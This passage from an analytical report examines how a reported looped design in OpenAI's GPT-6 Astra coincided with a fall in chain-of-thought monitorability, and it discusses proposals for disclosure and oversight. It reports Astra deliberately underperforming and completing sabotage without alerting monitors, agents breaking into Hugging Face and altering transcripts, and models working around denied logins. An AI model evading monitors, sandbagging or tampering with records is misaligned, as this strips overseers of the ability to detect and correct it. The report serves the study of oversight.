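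Objections followed within hours. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) argued that OpenAI was about to cross a safety red line. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reported a practical reason for concern from Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and reading their chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

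Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, soon replied that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could run the equivalent of at most 200 before writing a token. The earlier example, a model that takes 1,000 hidden steps, ran 60,000 layers. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down any long chain of reasoning.

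The figure uses GPT-4, a model from 2023, as its baseline, but a comparison with Sol would be more useful. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Pachocki also did not specify whether the figure covers one token or the whole run of computation between readable points. This matters because some looped designs can carry a hidden calculation across many tokens.

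OpenAI had still not clearly confirmed the design three months later. Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and when Hashim asked for details, the company pointed back to the same statement. The closest to a confirmation is Kahn's report that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, thought looping highly likely, but noted on about 9 September that there was no official confirmation and that Pachocki's figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. On 5 December, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

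### How much harder Astra is to monitor

GPT-6 Astra's fall in monitorability is better documented than its architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the fall among the most important facts about the launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls it a "substantial decrease".

The company tested this by having a second model answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. This monitor saw either the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. Its score depends on how often it detects the behaviour when present and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. The simplest version multiplies the two rates, so a monitor that is right in 80% of runs with the behaviour and 90% of runs without it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

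| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall in the first row came from shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty, which left the monitor less text to search for evidence. But length does not explain everything, because Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol on one test even when their chains were equally long. In that test, adding a patient's opinion to a health question changed Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of that opinion.

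Astra's better score for actions reflects a real improvement in two tests, where its final answers mentioned the hint more often. In another, it scored better only because it was worse than Sol at hiding a forbidden action.

OpenAI also tested the models' control over their chains of thought, with instructions such as writing only in lowercase. Longer chains are harder to control, so the fairest comparison uses chains of similar length. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the results were:

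| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published six months earlier, OpenAI had presented low control as reassuring.

Two examples from the system card show why Astra's control over its text matters and where that control may end. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A reader could not tell from the text how it got the answer. When told to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem, it did so, but a reader could still follow the calculation. The trivia question needed only recall, whereas the physics problem took several steps.

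OpenAI's tests of deliberate evasion fit this pattern. When told to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform without alerting monitors designed to detect underperformance, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task in unrelated text. The main danger therefore comes from harmful tasks that Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Monitors given both its actions and its text caught far more than monitors given only its text.

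The range of tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning has grown quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. That length is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the test. An earlier forecast from the same project, based on data up to April 2026, was that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

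### How much outsiders could see

The inspection method at stake is available mainly to OpenAI. Raschka points out that the company has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, so an ordinary user lost little. Outside testers depend on the access OpenAI gives them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought on two days of a three-day evaluation. It had never had access to Sol's chain of thought, so it could not compare the two.

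The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a post by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saying that the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra's raw reasoning and found it "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". Users can get summaries of the reasoning instead, but up to 80% of these were missing during the institute's long cybersecurity tests. The missing summaries are a failure of access rather than of design, but they would hinder an outside investigator just as much.

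### Whether looping was responsible

In his first reply, Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". The system card is more specific about one part of the decline, Astra's greater control over its text. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture changes do not explain this control, and fairly confident that no significant pressure came from grading the text directly. The control grew especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. It also rose with the ability to solve problems without writing.

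That claim covers control, but most of the fall in monitorability came from short chains of thought. OpenAI attributes these to Astra having less tendency, and less need, to write out its reasoning. OpenAI found in November that some architecture changes improve reasoning without text, so looping could have contributed to the shorter chains even if it had no effect on control.

Raschka doubts that looping did much to shorten Astra's reasoning chains, because capable models generally need fewer words. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar results, and nobody concludes that Sol is much less interpretable. The comparison is a good reason not to blame looping for every short chain. It is less useful for judging monitorability, because a short chain gives a monitor less to read whatever its cause, and when OpenAI compared chains of equal length, Astra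 still scored below Sol on monitorability at most lengths.

A more general defence of looping is that a model that runs 32 layers twice has the same depth as one that runs 64 layers once, so the two should be about equally hard to monitor. The looped model may be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing weights limits what it can compute. The earlier experiments on small looped models are consistent with this.

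The published evidence doesn't show whether looping caused any of the decline. The best test would be to train two versions of Astra that differed only in looping. OpenAI cites no such comparison in its statement of confidence, and nobody outside the company can make one.

### A setting that someone could raise

Many critics worried less about Astra itself than about what would follow. Making an ordinary model deeper means adding layers and training them, but the people running some looped models can choose the number of loops. Huginn's developers varied that number during training so that users could later choose 8, 32 or 64. A company under commercial pressure could raise the number without designing a new model.

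It is less clear that more loops would be worthwhile. Raschka reports that Huginn's results on a common-sense test hardly improved after eight loops, although its results in mathematics and programming continued to improve. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026, settled on two passes because more brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Developers of large models will have a strong reason to add loops if those models behave as Huginn does on mathematics, but little reason if they behave like Nanbeige.

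Several experts told Kahn that they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

Pachocki also feared a race, but blamed it on "confused reporting". Both fears can be justified. Rivals may adopt looping if they believe it helped Astra, whether or not it did. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing the details it has promised.

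### The case record for Astra

The reported motive is efficiency, but estimates of the saving vary widely. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison from September 2026 that held computation per token, total parameters and memory for keys and values roughly equal. In that comparison, looping reduced the training computation needed for a given prediction error by an estimated 6.8% to 18%. The Information emphasised performance rather than efficiency, so Astra could belong only in the broad class.

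"Weakened" is the best code for the effect. Astra still writes a chain of thought that monitors can use, especially when the chain is long, but the text shows less than Sol's did. The code applies whether or not looping was the cause.

Someone noticed the fall in monitorability before release, which is unusually early. The public learned of the reported design through a leak, but OpenAI measured and published the fall itself. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. OpenAI did both for Astra, though it did not explain the architecture.

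OpenAI released Astra despite the warnings, arguing that it was better behaved than Sol. It cited a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. However, OpenAI judged this behaviour by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes less could collect fewer flags without behaving any better. In another test, which depends less on the chain of thought, Sol worked around warnings such as a denied login in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

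OpenAI had much to gain from releasing Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra* advertises a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which Sol scored 7.8%. To compensate for the lost monitorability, the company promised additional chain-of-thought monitoring on the day of the leak, Gizmodo reported. It now monitors all customer use in which Astra operates tools, at what it calls significant computing cost.

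Two days was probably too short for public criticism to change a finished model. The case is therefore weak evidence about what an earlier warning could have achieved.

Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI might extend chain-of-thought monitoring, monitor activations or get models to write more, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI says in the system card that it will not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that models are aligned, but it does not give the limit.

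The count of thirteen excludes Astra. It is meant to help people judge cases like this one, so including Astra would partly assume the answer.

| Case record | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Motive | Reportedly saving computation (strict class, arguably broad only) |
| Handle before | A chain of thought that monitors could read |
| Effect | Weakened, with the cause in dispute |
| Noticed at the time | Yes, by outsiders two days before release and by OpenAI on the day |
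| Recovered | Not yet |

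## What the record implies for changes of reasoning format

The thirteen changes suggest a simple argument about written chains of thought:

1. New designs have often removed or weakened a way to inspect models.
2. A design that moves reasoning out of text would do the same.
3. Written reasoning has no special protection that earlier handles lacked.
4. People should therefore expect to learn less from written reasoning in future.

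Premise 1 is true of the changes as a whole, since nine of the thirteen removed a way to inspect models, but only one of the four efficiency-motivated changes did.

Premise 2 covers both looped models, which still write out their reasoning, and models like Coconut, which replace the written steps with hidden ones. Looping resembles the five changes that modified an existing neural design, one of which weakened a way to inspect the model. Using hidden steps resembles the seven changes that replaced readable parts with a learned network, all of which removed or weakened a way to inspect the model.

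A model that doesn't write down its reasoning steps gives people less to read, so the share of past changes that removed a way to inspect models adds little to the conclusion about hidden steps. The main uncertainty is whether developers will adopt such a model. The record doesn't show how likely that is, because it contains only designs that developers adopted. Most of the disagreement is therefore about premise 3.

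### Whether written reasoning is better protected

The companies that decide whether to keep written reasoning also use it. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, described its uses. Models that exploit a flaw in their training often write something like "Let's hack" first. Written reasoning has also exposed models that only pretended to have the goals their developers wanted, and it has revealed tests that gave misleading results because of bugs or memorised answers.

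Readable reasoning is also useful after an accident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). OpenAI reported that the monitor it had since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, then, the company had a useful way to inspect its agents but wasn't using it. The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the evaluator METR checked.

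Regular use has kept earlier ways of inspecting models in place mainly where keeping them sacrificed little performance, as with Google's search formula and lenders' scorecards. By analogy, written reasoning might remain in use if an alternative works slightly better, but perhaps not if the alternative works much better.

A second possible protection is that the warning came early. Fourteen months before the reports about Astra, Korbak and colleagues wrote that models with hidden reasoning "might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts". They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

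Warnings did not stop people from adopting random forests or end-to-end driving, but this record covers only designs that were adopted, so it leaves out any warning that prevented adoption. The warning about reasoning formats also has an advantage over Breiman's, because several of the people who wrote it work for the companies that will decide whether to change the format.

Text also has practical advantages. A transformer can train on a whole passage at once, but it couldn't if each position needed a hidden result from the one before. Search engines, programming tools and other companies' models work with text, so a model that reasons in hidden states still has to translate its results into text.

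Ordinary transformers' training advantage over recurrent models may be shrinking. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, explains that companies once used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training. The announcement of the model Grok 4 implied that its developer had used about the same amount for each. Recurrence is less of a handicap in later training because the model usually has to finish a whole answer before it gets any feedback. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) reports that a design that passes a hidden state from each token to the next got better results than ordinary transformers, without running extra layers for each token it generates.

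That design exposes a weakness in the argument that models will keep reasoning in text because text is useful. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* explains that a model can keep producing ordinary tokens while a hidden state carries information alongside them. Such a model could send plain English to a search engine or another model and still do its longest reasoning in the hidden state. Developers could therefore keep the practical advantages of text even if the model's reasoning no longer depended on what it wrote.

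Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models better at hard problems. Its readability was a by-product, like the readability of the attention maps that fused kernels later discarded.

### Whether developers will switch

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives six reasons to expect a switch to hidden reasoning and seven to doubt it. One reason to expect it is that text discards a lot of information. A model that chooses from 100,000 tokens can convey at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17, bits with each token. If it has 8,192 activations at each position, stored in 16 bits each, they take up 131,072 bits, nearly 8,000 times as many. However, much of the discarded information may be useless for the next step.

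The best reason to doubt a switch to hidden reasoning is probably that people have written down an enormous amount of step-by-step reasoning that models can train on, and no comparable collection of hidden reasoning exists. Readable reasoning also has commercial value, because customers and developers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction. When the post appeared, nobody had made hidden reasoning work at scale, despite considerable effort by researchers.

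The post counts a change as a switch only if the model can perform more than 10,000 large operations, such as matrix multiplications, in a row without passing through text. The deepest recent open transformer the post's author knew of could perform 470, five in each of its 94 layers. Running those layers four times would raise the number to 1,880, so modest looping would not count.

The author remained undecided about whether AI would keep reasoning in text. A prediction market at the time gave a 47% chance that early transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) would reason mainly in text, and the author thought the chance was slightly higher. But the author doubted that companies would keep readable reasoning for long if hidden reasoning proved much more capable.

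### Whether a switch would make oversight worse

Some people argue that hidden reasoning would be no worse for safety than written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that training a model's answers to please people can also change its written reasoning, because the same weights produce both. This training might affect hidden steps less because they look nothing like answers. Each hidden step might also contain a whole thought, which could be easier to decode than words whose meanings had drifted.

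The argument depends on a decoder that nobody has built for large models, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's method for small ones usually failed when the model's answer was wrong. Giving up readable text in favor of such a decoder would be a mistake today. But the argument is right that a company choosing a design for 2029 should compare hidden steps with the text models will write by then, which may be much harder to read than today's.

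Others value written reasoning but think it too fragile to rely on, and would rather invest in reading models' internals. Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous tasks may need little reasoning, and that future models may learn to hide the reasoning they do need. They recommend monitoring as an additional layer of safety, and warn that harmless-looking text could give people false confidence.

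For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and concludes that the properties oversight depends on are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. It describes chains of thought as the most informative source for monitoring, and methods for reading models' internals as promising but not ready to replace them.

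The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning would become dominant and whether monitoring a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm. The second question would matter much more if hidden reasoning did become dominant. In a personal comment on the report, Taylor described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible", but suggested that it might be much easier now than it will be later.

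UK AISI warns in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that the loss of a property that oversight depends on could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of these properties. It therefore asks developers to forecast whether the properties will last, so that their safety arguments do not "silently expire".

### From the historical share to an estimate

The chance that a change of format will have weakened the written reasoning of leading models by the end of 2029 depends, for each design, on how likely developers are to adopt it and how likely it is to weaken written reasoning if they do. The historical share of 69% is not an estimate of this chance, because it covers only changes that developers adopted.

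The record offers a starting point for the second number. Since seven out of seven is too few cases to justify certainty, the reader could use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary case with each outcome:

looping: (1 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 29%

hidden steps: (7 + 1) / (7 + 2) = 89%

The chances of adoption have to come from elsewhere. The table uses made-up figures for three readers with different expectations.

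| Reader | Only looping adopted | Hidden steps adopted | Written reasoning weakened by the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects text to last | 30% | 5% | 13% |
| Undecided | 40% | 25% | 34% |
| Expects a switch | 30% | 60% | 62% |

The undecided reader's result, for example, is 0.40 × 0.29 + 0.25 × 0.89 = 0.34, or 34%. All three results are below 69%, and they differ only because the chances of adoption differ. Someone who thinks looping is more harmful than most past architecture changes should use a figure higher than 29%.

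These results cover only the effect of the format. Better prediction and training on the text can also make written reasoning less informative. If the undecided reader gives such causes a 60% chance of doing so, independent of the format, the total chance of a weakening is 1 − 0.66 × 0.40, or about 74%. UK AISI has already measured a weakening, so 60% may be too low.

People may notice a loss even if no one prevents it. Four of the nine past losses went unnoticed at the time, but for changes of reasoning format, warnings have already been published, and both OpenAI and the UK institute test for the problem. The undecided reader might therefore put the chance of an unreported loss in a released model at only 5%. The chance would be higher for a model that a company used only internally, because outsiders could not test it.

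The warnings may do much less to prevent a loss. Suppose the undecided reader gives hidden steps a 25% chance of adoption, but would have given them 30% if nobody had cared about monitoring. The warnings would then prevent one switch in six, and the chance that a change of format weakens written reasoning would fall from 38% to 34%. A reader who expects companies to act on their employees' advice could assume a larger effect. The examples of Google and the lenders support that assumption mainly where hidden reasoning would improve performance only a little.

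### Proposals that would make a loss visible

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advised developers to prefer, "all else equal", architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, until people can learn as much from a model's internals as from that reasoning. The Forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* also suggests that a developer might turn down a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible.

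The condition "all else equal" excludes most real decisions, because developers usually consider a new architecture when it is faster or more capable than the old one. The Forum also says that other considerations may override its advice. But it asks developers to count the harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage before they choose a design, and there is little sign that anyone did the equivalent for most of the thirteen changes.

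Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, focuses on disclosure. It proposes that companies publish the approximate range of opaque serial depth across their most advanced models, including internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Companies would not have to reveal their designs, because outside evaluators could check the figures by interviewing employees, who could also report false claims to the evaluators.

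A company could give each figure as a multiple of the depth of a well-known open model. If its deepest model went from 1.2 times that depth in March to nine times in September, outsiders would know the new model could do far more hidden reasoning, though not how. Even a doubling would be notable, since *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* equates it to years of growth in ordinary models. Including prototypes in these figures would give critics a chance to object before the company has spent most of the money.

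Redwood also wants companies to share their evidence about monitorability and have outside experts review it about every six months. In one suggested test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one while a monitor reads its reasoning. Testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Without that training, a model that deliberately did badly at evading the monitor could seem easier to monitor than it was.

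Finally, companies would publish a policy stating which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would reassure them, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. They would also disclose roughly how much of their research goes into those architectures.

Published depth figures would not reveal every loss. Redwood points out that agents could pass each other parts of their stored keys and values, which would let them communicate without text while adding little depth. It therefore also suggests tracking how well models perform without writing out their reasoning, compared with their overall ability. If performance without written reasoning improved unusually fast after a design change, outsiders would have reason to suspect the design.

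Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice, including OpenAI, already have to make some disclosures. Constantin says they must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. If a model reasoned in hidden states, those samples would not show how it reached its answers.

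O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it, a firmer position than the Forum's. A law based on that principle could resemble the American requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit. It would be much harder to enforce, because a lender has to explain one refusal at a time, whereas an AI agent may take thousands of actions in a single task.
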